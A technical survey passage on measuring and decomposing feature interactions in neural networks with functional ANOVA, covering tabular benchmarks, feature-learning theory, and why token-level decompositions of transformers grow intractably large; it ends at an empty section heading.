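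For example, a neuron with output weight 3 and input weights 2, 1 and 0.1 contributes 3 to the interaction between x₁ and x₂, but only 0.3 to any interaction that includes x₃. Using the smallest input weight makes sense because a neuron can't create an interaction with an input whose weight is zero. The team also found that in the best quadratic approximation to a neuron with two inputs, the coefficient of x₁x₂ is nearly proportional to the smaller weight, with a factor that varies by less than 20%.

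Ranking pairs this way requires only some arithmetic on the weights. For higher orders, the algorithm sorts each neuron's weights and scores only the sets of inputs with the two largest weights, the three largest and so on, so p inputs give at most p − 1 candidates per neuron instead of about 2ᵖ. Choosing where to cut off the ranking takes more computation, because it involves training additive networks with more and more of the top interactions until the accuracy matches that of the original network.

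In tests on ten artificial functions, the method scored 0.92 on average at distinguishing interacting pairs of inputs from non-interacting ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Additive Groves, a tree-based method, scored 0.87 and was orders of magnitude slower. The test networks had four hidden layers, but the method reads interactions only from the connections into the first hidden layer and summarises the later layers as one number for each neuron in the first.

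On real data, the method found some interactions among many more than two inputs. Modeling California house prices required only two pairwise interactions, but the bicycle data, here with 12 inputs, required 12 interactions averaging 4.7 inputs each, and a letter-recognition task required a single interaction among all 16 inputs. These interactions may include too many inputs, because the method often mistakes a group of linked pairs, such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, for one three-way interaction, and correlated inputs can produce false interactions.

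Separate evidence suggests that the bicycle data involve more than pairwise interactions. In *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, Tsang, Liu and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that limits the interaction order. With a limit of two, the error on the bicycle data was 0.31 standard deviations of the rental count. It fell to 0.26 with a limit of three and 0.24 with a limit of four, while an ordinary network reached 0.22. A tree-based GA2M, which is also limited to pairs, scored 0.307, so the pairs-only result was not specific to their training method. LIFE's list of the strongest pairs may well be correct, but an accurate model of these data also seems to need interactions among three or more variables.

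The same paper shows why the first layer is the best place to look for interactions. In networks trained on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, which has two separate pairwise interactions, the first layer largely kept the pairs apart, but nearly all the second-layer neurons that involved either pair mixed all four inputs. Someone reading the second layer would therefore see a four-way interaction that the data do not contain. Single-hidden-layer networks avoid this problem with deep networks because they have no second layer.

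### Exact integrals

With five inputs, a good numerical estimate of one functional ANOVA average can take at least 10,000 evaluations of the model. *Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024) reduces this to 32 by training a network N(x) so that its mixed partial derivative, taken once with respect to every input, fits the data. This derivative, rather than N itself, makes the predictions. Integration undoes differentiation, so the average of the model over any group of inputs is a signed sum of values at the corners of their range.

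Take the model x₁x₂ with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. A network that computes N = x₁²x₂²/4 has the right mixed derivative. The model's average is

N(1, 1) − N(1, 0) − N(0, 1) + N(0, 0) = 1/4

To find the main effect of x₁, we differentiate N with respect to x₁ only, which gives x₁x₂²/2. The value of this at x₂ = 1 minus its value at x₂ = 0 is x₁/2, and subtracting the constant term, 1/4, gives the main effect, x₁/2 − 1/4. Subtracting the constant and both main effects from the model leaves the interaction, (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2). The same method gives terms of every order from one trained network. On a standard test function with three inputs, the estimated variances were close to the known values, and the terms that should have been zero were almost exactly zero.

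The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs K, because averaging over all of them takes 2ᴷ evaluations and training has to differentiate the network K times. Limmer's team found the method practical up to about 10 inputs. With seven inputs, training took 858 seconds instead of 121. The method also lost accuracy on some real datasets. On measurements of aircraft wing noise, its error with all interactions included was 0.090, about twice an ordinary network's 0.044.

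Neural-ANOVA also assumes that the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed, and it works poorly with ReLU networks. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its mixed derivative is zero everywhere except where the pieces meet, where it is undefined. Limmer et al. found that ReLU lost much of its expressive power and suggested vanishing derivatives as the reason. To decompose a LIFE network with Neural-ANOVA, we would first have to train a smoother network to imitate it, and the integrals would be exact only for the smoother network.

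### Oblique projections

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, start from a trained network and use the fact that its final layer is linear. For each input, they run the data through the network twice, once with only that input varying and the others fixed at their averages, and once with that input fixed and all the others varying. They record the activations of the last hidden layer both times.

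An input's activations usually overlap with those of the other inputs, so crediting the input with everything its own activations can predict would count some effects twice. The method first uses regression to remove whatever the other inputs' activations can explain from both the predictions and the input's own activations. It then regresses what is left of the predictions on what is left of the activations. This is an oblique projection, and it gives one curve per input. Whatever the curves don't explain goes into a single interaction residual.

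This takes little computation for small networks. For N records and d neurons in the last hidden layer, the computation per input grows roughly as Nd² + d³. In image networks, with internal channels as the inputs, the one-time calibration typically took 7 seconds for a layer of 512 channels and 14 to 25 minutes for layers of 1,280. Evaluating a curve at a new point then takes one pass through the network and a weighted sum.

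On an artificial function with known components, |x₁| + x₂³ + exp(x₃) + sin(2x₄), the curves matched the true ones with an R² of 0.989, against 0.966 for a version of SHAP. This is a good result, but the function has no interactions, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method handles them, which is the harder part of the problem. Separating the residual into pairwise terms requires an additional projection for each pair of inputs, or 36 for the nine bicycle inputs. Caicedo and colleagues tried to measure interaction by the overall size of the residual, but found it hard to interpret.

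### A single neuron can have any order

All these methods have to deal with a basic property of ReLU neurons. Suppose that k inputs can each be 0 or 1, and consider

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ − (k − 1))

If every input is 1, the sum is k and the neuron outputs 1. If any input is 0, the sum is at most k − 1 and the neuron outputs 0. The neuron therefore computes the product x₁x₂…xₖ exactly for any k. For k = 2, it is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

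This neuron's weights are easy to read. They are all 1, and there are only two local equations, one with every slope equal to 0 and one with every slope equal to 1. But if the k inputs are independent and each equals 1 half of the time, functional ANOVA splits the neuron into 2ᵏ − 1 terms besides the constant, all with the same variance. For k = 10, only 55 of the 1,023 terms are main effects or pairs, and together they account for 5% of the variance. If each input equals 1 in 90% of cases, the same 55 terms account for 89%. Real networks may be closer to one case or the other, but we can't tell which from the weights.

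The methods also give different results for this neuron. Weight-based detection gives the full set of k inputs the same strength as any pair, so the high-order interaction is at least among the candidates. LIFE's smoothing shows only pairs, because it has no plot for anything else. If k is 3 or more and each input averages 0.5, no single input can switch the neuron on while the others stay at their averages, so the oblique projections give flat curves even though the true main effects are not flat.

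A single neuron with clean weights can be read as a rule that checks whether all k conditions hold, but this reading doesn't use main effects or pairwise interactions. Trained neurons are also rarely so tidy. Most of their weights are nonzero, and Tsang's team note that a neuron with q nonzero weights can imply up to 2^q interactions. With 116 neurons that overlap and partly cancel, a reader would have to combine 116 inexact rules.

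A different kind of neuron makes the order visible. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient hinging hyperplanes neural network and its application in nonlinear system identification*, use hinges that depend on one input each and combine them by taking the minimum, as in

min(max(0, x₁ − β₁), max(0, x₃ − β₃))

This neuron depends only on x₁ and x₃, so a reader can find the highest possible order by counting the inputs inside the minimum. The terms still need purification, since the minimum of two hinges contains main effects as well as an interaction. A single hidden layer does not guarantee low-order terms, so the designer must also limit how many inputs each neuron may combine. Without such a limit, a neuron can compute the minimum of x₁, …, xₖ, which is again the product of all k inputs when each is 0 or 1.

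## How much of a small model do main effects and pairs capture, and why?

A single ReLU neuron can compute an interaction of any order, so an ordinary network's design doesn't limit it to main effects and pairs. Trained networks may still compute little else, and most of those trained on tabular data seem to.

Ferrere and colleagues measured this by training a network on each of six standard datasets, applying their decomposition for continuous inputs, and keeping terms up to order one or two. Each small network has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, or about 11,500 weights and biases for eight inputs. The depth makes no difference to the method, because it uses only the network's outputs.

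| Dataset | Rows | Inputs | Network's score on the data | Highest order kept | Reconstruction R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 17,379 | 8 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.91 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 8 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Census income | 48,842 | 14 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Electrical grid | 10,000 | 12 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 81 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.89 |

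The score on the data is classification accuracy or R², depending on the task. For three of the networks, curves alone reproduce 88% to 94% of the variance. In the superconductivity network, 81 curves account for 89% of the variance in its output, even though there are 3,240 possible pairs. Boosted trees trained on the same datasets gave similar values, from 0.85 to 0.92. Decomposing each network took less than six seconds on a laptop.

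Ferrere and colleagues call the trained models highly additive, but they present the experiments as a proof of concept and say that the results do not exclude higher-order effects. The unexplained variance may come from such effects or from their deliberately simple estimator. They also argue that an explanation should not aim for 100%, because the last few percent are largely noise. This is their weakest argument, because someone who wants to know what a model will do also needs to know how it responds to unusual inputs. R² is an average, so it can be high even when the errors on those inputs are large.

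They also applied the estimator to neural additive models, which contain only main effects, so a perfect estimator would score 1. It scored 1.00 on two datasets but only 0.94 on California housing, where it scored 0.89 for a model limited to main effects and pairs. Some of the 12% missing from the housing network is therefore probably estimation error. The estimator builds its curves from polynomials of degree ten or less, which cannot fit sharp jumps such as the ones Agarwal and colleagues found in house prices at the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles.

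The diabetes result may instead be too high. With eight inputs, pairwise terms and polynomials up to degree five, the estimator has 741 candidate functions for 768 patients. A selection step discards many of them, but an R² of 0.99 on so few patients could still be partly due to overfitting.

The errors that Tsang's team reported for the bicycle data imply that networks limited to pairwise interactions explained roughly 90% of the variance in rentals, and unrestricted networks roughly 95%. Higher-order interactions therefore added only about five percentage points.

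Main effects alone can still be misleading on these data. In the bicycle network, they give the day of the week 2% of the total importance, while KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, gives it 10%. SHAP values also include each input's share of its interactions, and the day of the week matters mostly by changing the effect of the hour.

### Accuracy without higher orders

Researchers can also test whether higher-order interactions matter by training a model that cannot represent them and comparing its accuracy with that of an unrestricted model. The two best-known models of this kind are neural additive models and explainable boosting machines (EBMs). An EBM is a GA2M made of very shallow decision trees. Its training algorithm cycles through the inputs, improving each one's curve a little at a time, and also fits a limited number of pairwise interactions.

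Agarwal and colleagues compared neural additive models with linear models and unrestricted networks. On California housing, the error was 0.728 for linear regression, 0.562 for the additive model and 0.492 for the unrestricted network, so replacing straight lines with curves achieved 70% of the unrestricted network's improvement over linear regression. On a dataset of credit scores, it achieved 84%. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the additive model and the unrestricted network scored almost the same, 0.830 and 0.832, where 1 is perfect.

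Adding pairs closes much of the remaining gap. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced ANOVA-TPNN, which builds each interaction from products of one-input functions that average to zero. Every term then satisfies the functional ANOVA condition for independent inputs throughout training, so the model needs no purification. On California housing, its error was 0.614 with main effects alone and 0.512 with pairs, compared with 0.518 for an unrestricted network and 0.452 for XGBoost. Across nine datasets, the version with pairs tied with XGBoost in average rank and ranked better than the unrestricted network.

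One of the nine tasks was letter recognition, on which Tsang's method had found an interaction among all 16 inputs. Adding pairs raised the score from 0.900 to 0.984, but XGBoost reached 0.997, so the pairwise model was still about five times as far from a perfect score.

Comparisons by a method's inventors tend to favor it, so an independent benchmark is more informative. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept only the 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met its standards. It then tuned 16 kinds of model, trying 200 settings for most of them, and ranked them by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to beat it on 91% of datasets.

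| Model, tuned and ensembled where possible | Elo rating | Average gap to the best model on each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM (main effects and pairs) | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

The EBM came eleventh of the 16. By these ratings, it should beat the linear model on about 90% of datasets and RealMLP on about 17%. The last column shows how much lower the best model's error was, on average. By that measure, curves and pairs recover about two thirds of the difference between a linear model and the best network. This result is weaker than Park's, but probably closer to what a careful user would find.

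The best models have since moved further ahead. The most accurate are now tabular foundation models, transformers pretrained on huge numbers of tables, mostly synthetic. They take a new training table as context and make predictions without further training. In October 2026, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported ratings for 99 entries on the same 51 datasets. Kumo-Tabular led with 1957 points, and LightGBM had 1410. In 2025 the EBM was 240 points behind LightGBM.

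This gap does not measure higher-order interactions. A foundation model may also score higher because its training helps it estimate curves and pairs from little data. Where data are plentiful and the outcome is noisy, the gap can vanish. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tests an EBM and nine other models on 88,413 people. In one of its main comparisons, the EBM scored 0.8430, an ordinary network 0.8432, CatBoost (another boosted-tree method) 0.8439 and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for everyone, and TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

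Low orders also fail badly on some datasets. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of ANOVA-TPNN that searches for interactions of any order by trying to add one input at a time to existing terms. On Madelon, where chance is 0.5, ANOVA-TPNN scored 0.587, the new version 0.854 and XGBoost 0.884. The most important term the search found involved four inputs. On Servo, a small dataset about a control mechanism, the new version reduced the error from 0.594 to 0.351.

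The designers of Madelon, an artificial dataset, put clusters of points at the corners of a five-dimensional cube and labelled the clusters at random so that single inputs and pairs would give little information about the label. Madelon proves that such data can exist, but it is weak evidence that they are common.

### Why low orders go so far

The data are part of the explanation, because people who design a table choose columns that mean something individually, such as age or blood pressure. Statisticians also have a long-standing rule of thumb, the hierarchical principle, that lower-order effects usually matter more. A stricter rule, the heredity principle, allows an interaction only if its inputs also have main effects. In *GAMI-Net*, Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020) built the weak form of this rule into a network, so that it considers a pair only if at least one of its inputs has an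 important main effect. They support the principle by citing a meta-analysis of published factorial experiments, which vary several factors at once. They also believe, but do not test, that interactions above order two are rarer still.

The input distribution also helps, because unbalanced inputs can shift variance to lower orders, as they did for x₁·x₂, and inputs in real tables are rarely balanced. Main effects and pairs account for 57% of the variance even in the product of three independent inputs that are each +1 in 75% of cases and −1 otherwise.

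The rest of the explanation is that a network can only use interactions that training has found, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly with their order. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

The clearest theory covers extremely wide networks. With a standard choice of scale, each weight in such a network hardly moves during training, and the network behaves like a kernel method. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel method predicts by combining the training answers, with coefficients that depend on similarity. For these networks, the kernel is fixed before training.

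Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari worked out what such a network can learn when its inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with d large. If the number of training examples is well above dᵏ but well below dᵏ⁺¹, the network learns the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree k and essentially nothing of higher degree. For d = 100, the threshold dᵏ is ten thousand examples for degree two and a million for degree three.

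This is because the kernel gives each degree a roughly constant total weight, which the terms of that degree share equally. There are about dᵏ/k! terms of degree k, so each gets a weight proportional to 1/dᵏ. The method can fit a term only when the number of examples times this weight is large. A target that consists of a single triple therefore needs as many examples as one that uses all of them, because the kernel gives every triple the same weight.

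A term's degree is the sum of its exponents, while its order is the number of different inputs it contains. So x₁³ has degree three but is a main effect, and x₁³x₂² has degree five but is a pairwise interaction. Degree and order coincide when each input is −1 or +1, because squares then equal 1, and the same scaling holds for such inputs.

This theory only partly explains the six networks above. With eight inputs, 8⁴ is only 4,096, so the 20,640 rows of housing data should be enough to learn fourth-order terms, if a result for large d applies to d = 8. The housing network's low order must therefore come mainly from the data. The theory fits the superconductivity network better. With 81 inputs, its 21,263 rows fall between d² (about 6,600) and d³ (about 530,000).

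### Networks that learn features

Ordinary networks can avoid this limit because their weights do move during training. Through feature learning, a neuron can come to depend on a few useful inputs and ignore the rest, so the network no longer has to treat every triple of inputs alike.

Emmanuel Abbe and several co-authors showed which interactions a network finds easily in this way. Suppose that the inputs are independent, balanced and equal to −1 or +1, and compare two targets:

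x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

x₁x₂x₃

The first is a staircase, in which each term multiplies the one before it by a new input. At the start of training, all weights are small. The term x₁ correlates with the output on its own, so the weights on x₁ grow first. Once a neuron responds to x₁, the term x₁x₂ provides a clear signal to increase its weight on x₂. The third term then does the same for x₃.

The second target has no simpler term for the network to learn first. The signal for increasing a neuron's weight on x₁ is proportional to the product of its weights on x₂ and x₃. Random initial weights are typically about 1/√d in size, so the signal is only about 1/d. Detecting it against the noise takes about d² examples.

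Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz generalised this with the leap, the largest number of new inputs the network must learn at once. A staircase has leap 1 and a pure triple has leap 3. They conjectured that training which uses each example once needs about d examples for a leap of 1 or 2, and about d^(leap − 1) for larger leaps. They proved a version of this for a class of functions with Gaussian inputs, under technical assumptions about how training proceeds. The table applies these formulas to d = 100, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, so the numbers are only orders of magnitude.

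| Target | Fixed kernel | Network that learns features |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 10,000 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Feature learning makes high-order interactions easy to learn if lower-order terms lead up to them. The heredity principle therefore has a counterpart in training, where a network most easily learns interactions among inputs that already have lower-order effects.

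Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025), in *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, found the same pattern in a different model. They multiply each input by a weight before passing it to a kernel method, and learn the weights along with the prediction. Learning can converge only to a stationary point, where a small change in any weight brings no first-order improvement. Suppose the model uses the Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak, the relevant inputs are independent, and the penalty on complexity is small enough. Then every stationary point within a bounded region gives a nonzero weight to each input with a main effect.

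An input that matters only through interactions is harder to find. While the weights of the inputs it interacts with are zero, the gradient on its own weight may also be zero, and learning can stop with all of these weights at zero. Once the other inputs' weights are well above zero, any stationary point must include this input too.

The choice of kernel also matters. At the start, when all weights are zero, the smoother Gaussian kernel responds only to linear effects, so it can miss an input with a U-shaped main effect. Both kernels can approximate practically any function, so they differ in what they learn, not in what they can represent. These results assume unlimited data and describe where learning can stop, but not how many examples it needs or what path training takes.

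For a language model trained on ten trillion tokens, or about 10¹³ examples of predicting the next token, the fixed-kernel rule gives no single answer, because it depends on what counts as an input. The examples would be enough for order six with 100 inputs, and for order three with 10,000. If there is a separate input for every combination of 1,000 positions and 100,000 possible tokens, then d is 10⁸ and there are too few examples even for pairs.

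Large language models learn features, so the staircase results are the better guide, although text is far from the independent, balanced inputs they assume. They predict that learning is not limited to pairs, so a model trained on so much data should learn many high-order interactions, especially those that build on simpler patterns already useful for prediction. But a high-order rule with no lower-order effects should remain hard to learn. The success of pairs on tables with 8 or 81 columns is therefore poor evidence that pairs will be enough for language.

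### Equally accurate models with different curves

Even on tabular data, high accuracy does not guarantee that the curves are right. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy Are GAMs?* (2021), Chang, Tan and colleagues compared many ways of training GAMs and found that equally accurate models could show different and even contradictory patterns for the same data. They also found that models using only a few inputs could miss real patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. This is a serious objection because the case for additive models depends on people looking at the curves and believing them.

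Agarwal and colleagues trained two neural additive models to predict deaths in intensive care, each with a different type of neuron. One model's curves had sharp jumps and the other's were smooth, but both models scored about 0.829. A doctor checking whether risk jumps at a particular value would reach a different conclusion from each model's curves.

The direction of a curve can change too. Park and colleagues classified people in celebrity photographs as male or female, using 39 attributes predicted by an image network. "No Beard" and "Wearing Lipstick" should both make "male" less likely. The two curves sloped downwards when Park's team required them to, but without this requirement the model could give the opposite pattern with similar accuracy.

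The first of several replies is that some of the disagreement arises because the terms are not unique, and that this part disappears when a model satisfies the functional ANOVA conditions. Park and colleagues trained each model on ten random samples of the data and measured how much its terms varied, on a scale where 0 means that all ten versions agree. For models with pairs on California housing, ANOVA-TPNN scored 0.035 and neural additive models 0.071. ANOVA-TPNN was the most stable of three methods on all nine datasets when the models included pairs, and on eight when they had main effects alone. But the model in the photograph example already satisfies the conditions, so uniqueness cannot be the whole solution. When inputs are closely related, the data may not determine which of them to credit.

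Another approach is to show how much the models disagree. Agarwal and colleagues train an ensemble and plot all its curves on one graph, semi-transparent, with shading to show the amount of data. Where the curves spread out, a reader knows not to trust the shape. The Bayesian version of ANOVA-TPNN instead draws a 95% interval around each curve. This is good practice, but it only shows where models of one type differ. Smooth models, for example, can agree closely on a curve that has no jump, even if the data contain one.

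Chang's team recommended tree-based GAMs, such as EBMs, as the best balance of accuracy and faithfulness to the data. Knowledge from outside the data also helps, as the requirement on the beard and lipstick curves shows, but it can hide a real, surprising pattern.

The objection is much weaker if the aim is to explain a particular trained model. Two equally accurate networks may compute different functions, and a correct decomposition should then give different curves for each. The curves have to match the network, and the data are needed only to estimate how common each input is. An auditor of a deployed model needs this kind of explanation, but the objection still holds for a doctor who wants to learn about pneumonia itself.

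People also have to read the curves correctly. In 2020 Hegselmann and colleagues asked twelve clinicians to review eight curves and heat maps from a GA2M trained on a clinical task. The clinicians correctly judged 83% of true-or-false statements about the plots and mostly felt certain they understood them, but had more trouble with complicated shapes. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and guessing would give 50%.

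Data scientists did worse in a study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, also from 2020. The researchers observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 others who worked with either a GAM or SHAP. Many trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. Some trusted the model simply because there was a graph. Better training and clearer graphs could help. Because a GAM's graphs match its predictions exactly, they give a careful reader correct information, but they don't prevent careless reading.

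## How large would a complete decomposition of a language model be?

The networks that Ferrere and colleagues decomposed had between 8 and 81 inputs, so a patient reader could look at every curve. A frontier model takes many thousands of tokens as input, each from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. At that scale, it matters whether a decomposition exists, whether it is small enough to store or read, and whether anyone can compute it. Answering one of these questions often leaves the other two open.

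A complete decomposition exists for any language model with a fixed maximum prompt length. Each token position is one input, and the output is the model's score, or logit, for one particular next token. The fixed length makes the number of possible prompts finite, and Ferrere and colleagues proved that every function of finitely many categorical inputs has a functional ANOVA decomposition, however strongly the inputs depend on one another. For n positions, it has 2ⁿ terms, counting the constant. This guarantee is weak because the term that involves all n positions can account for whatever the smaller terms leave over, so even a table of random numbers has an exact decomposition.

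### Counting the entries

Each term is a table with one entry for every combination of tokens at its positions. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a term of order j has Vʲ entries, and the functional ANOVA conditions leave (V − 1)ʲ of them free to vary. For prompts with n positions, the free entries of all 2ⁿ terms add up to Vⁿ, which is the number of possible prompts. A complete decomposition is therefore as large as a list of the model's output for every prompt. With 1,000 positions and 100,000 tokens, that is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries.

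Truncation at order k leaves

Σ C(n, j) · (V − 1)ʲ, with j running from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of n.

| Order | Terms | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 499,500 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 166 million | 1.7 × 10²³ |

The pairwise tables alone have more entries than any current model has parameters, and they would fill about 10 petabytes at two bytes per entry. These sizes are for a single logit. Decomposing the full set of next-token scores would make them 100,000 times larger.

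Sparsity could shrink these numbers, since most entries may be zero or irrelevant. If only r different inputs occur, Ferrere's method needs at most r building blocks to reproduce the model exactly on those inputs. For a corpus with ten trillion different contexts, that means up to ten trillion coefficients, which is no better than listing the model's output for each context. The method only saves space if far fewer building blocks are enough.

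The number of building blocks needed varies widely. On the mushroom data, Ferrere and colleagues reproduced a classifier almost perfectly with 86 building blocks, all of them for main effects. On three larger datasets, main effects alone gave a reconstruction R² of 0.45 for a model of the board game Connect-4, 0.36 for one of the video game Dota 2, and 0.003 for a small transformer that classifies poker hands. A single card is almost no help in judging a poker hand, because the hand's value depends on which cards match. For a network that reads black-and-white handwritten digits, 674 building blocks gave an R² of 0.54, 5,000 gave 0.83 and 10,000 gave 0.86, with the search for interactions limited to nearby pixels. Language also involves matching, such as verbs with subjects and pronouns with names, but we can only learn how sparse its interactions are by measuring them.

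Shared structure could shrink the decomposition further. If the interaction between two tokens depends on the distance between them and not on their absolute positions, 999 tables replace 499,500. If each table is also the product of a 100,000 × 100 matrix and a 100 × 100,000 matrix, it takes 20 million numbers instead of 10 billion. All the tables together then take about 2 × 10¹⁰ numbers, which is fewer than the number of parameters in many language models.

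A tensor train can compress a huge table much further than a pairwise decomposition can. It stores the table as a chain of small arrays, one for each input, and computes any entry by multiplying one matrix from each array. With 10 × 10 matrices, 1,000 positions and 100,000 tokens, 10¹⁰ numbers define all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) proved that exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for models in this form, as long as the input distribution has the same form. They also showed that decision trees, linear models and some simple recurrent networks can be converted to this form. Nobody has shown that a large language model can be converted using matrices of manageable size.

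The decomposition also has to be small in a form that a person can read, because a small file can still be unreadable. A language model, for example, is itself a compressed version of its 10⁵⁰⁰⁰-entry table.

### Why text breaks the usual assumptions

Text contains far too few of the possible token combinations to determine a unique functional ANOVA. For example, the token "Angeles" nearly always follows "Los", so a decomposition can credit a prediction about California to either token or split it between them. Ferrere and colleagues suggest looking for a principle for choosing among the valid decompositions, such as preferring the sparsest. That would make the decomposition unique, but the analyst would still be choosing the principle.

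Positions are also poor inputs, because they have no fixed meaning. If we add one word to the start of a prompt, every later token moves by one position and gets its main effect from a different table, although the prompt's meaning has barely changed. Counting positions backwards from the end solves this case, but a word inserted in the middle then shifts everything before it.

The hardest problem may be that we have to compare a token with something to measure its effect, and there is no neutral value for an absent token. A black pixel is a passable substitute for a missing one in an image, but deleting a token from text moves its neighbours, and a blank symbol in mid-sentence may never have appeared in the model's training data. Many SHAP methods fill the gaps with values from other examples, which in text would mean splicing two unrelated passages together and measuring the model's response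 to nonsense.

We could instead average only over real passages that contain the tokens we keep, but a corpus will usually contain no other passage that matches a few dozen tokens at fixed positions. A second language model could write plausible text around the kept tokens, though the decomposition would then also depend on that model.

### Transformers small enough to write out

For very small transformers, researchers do have a nearly exact account in terms of tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, began with a transformer that has no layers at all. It multiplies the current token by an embedding matrix W_E to get a vector, then multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix W_U to get the logits. The whole model is the product

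W_U W_E

which is a table with one entry for each pair of current token and next token. Since the model has no access to earlier tokens, the best it can do is approximate how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". These pairs include the predicted token, so in terms of its inputs the model has only one main effect, that of the current token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries.

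The next model has one attention layer and no MLP layer. The attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and add up their results. If we leave out position and some rescaling, as Elhage's team mostly did, the logit of a candidate next token c is

logit(c) = D(b, c) + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ · Oₕ(tⱼ, c)

Here b is the current token and tⱼ is the token at position j. D is the table from the model without layers, and Oₕ gives the change in the logit of c when head h puts all its attention on tⱼ. The attention share aₕⱼ comes from another table, Sₕ, through the softmax formula:

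aₕⱼ = exp(Sₕ(b, tⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(Sₕ(b, tₖ))

The large entries of S and O combine into what Elhage's team call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the logit of a third. For example, "keep" followed later by "in" raises the logit of "mind", and "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the logit of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset". Most heads use much of their capacity to copy earlier tokens to places where they would fit. A skip-trigram involves two input tokens and one output token, so it is a pairwise interaction.

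Compression can also cause errors in these models. A table with a separate entry for every skip-trigram would have 50,000³ entries, or about 10¹⁴, while S and O together have 5 billion for each head. S links "keep" to "in" and "at", and O links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither links "in" to "mind" or "at" to "bay". A head that raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the heads they examined.

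"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" argues that no algorithmic mystery remains in one-layer models, but concedes that the reader is left with "a giant pile of cards". Each attention head has two tables with 2.5 billion entries each, far too many for anyone to keep in mind.

Even this account is not strictly a sum of skip-trigrams. The logits are linear in the tokens if we freeze the attention shares, but in a real run each share depends on the whole context, because every token appears in the softmax denominator. Elhage's team acknowledge this in a footnote, but it matters a good deal here.

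Suppose the current token is "in", and a head that puts all its attention on "keep" adds 5 to the logit of "mind". In the softmax, "keep" has a weight of 8, an ordinary token has a weight of 1 and a programming keyword has a weight of 31. Neither an ordinary token nor a keyword changes the logit directly. If the earlier tokens are "keep" and two ordinary ones, "keep" gets 8/10 of the attention and adds 4. If a keyword replaces one of the ordinary tokens, "keep" gets 8/40 and adds only 1. The keyword has no effect without "keep", so this change of −3 is an interaction between the two, measured from a context of ordinary tokens. The attention scores also depend on the current token, so the effect involves three inputs. A longer context brings in more inputs, up to all n.

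Two attention heads can together compute something that no sum of skip-trigrams can. For example, one earlier token might be A or B and another C or D, where the right answer is "yes" for A with C or B with D, and "no" otherwise. If B is present, the first head attends to it and adds nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the other token and raises "yes" for C or "no" for D. If A is present, the second head attends to it and adds nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the other token and raises "no" for C or "yes" for D. Together the heads always give the right answer, although knowing only one of the earlier tokens leaves the odds at 50–50. Skip-trigrams are a good approximation only where the softmax denominator varies little between contexts.

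A second attention layer adds composition, because its heads work on vectors that the first layer has changed. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. A first-layer head copies information about each token to the position after it. A second-layer head then looks for positions whose preceding token matches the current one, and raises the logit of the token it finds there. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier, the head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". Elhage's team found that induction heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they do not rely on which words usually go together.

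An induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This rule takes one sentence to state, but a decomposition by tokens has to list every combination of the three tokens that satisfies it, because it can't express "the same token as before". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, there are about 2.5 trillion such combinations.

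A head can also move information that another head has already moved. Elhage's team call such a chain a virtual head. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, which makes 9,216 heads and about 42 million possible chains of two. Removing the chains made little difference in a small two-layer model, but the team expected them to matter more in larger models. The team also left out MLP layers, which hold two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer and whose neurons can each create interactions of any order.

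### How hard the exact computation is

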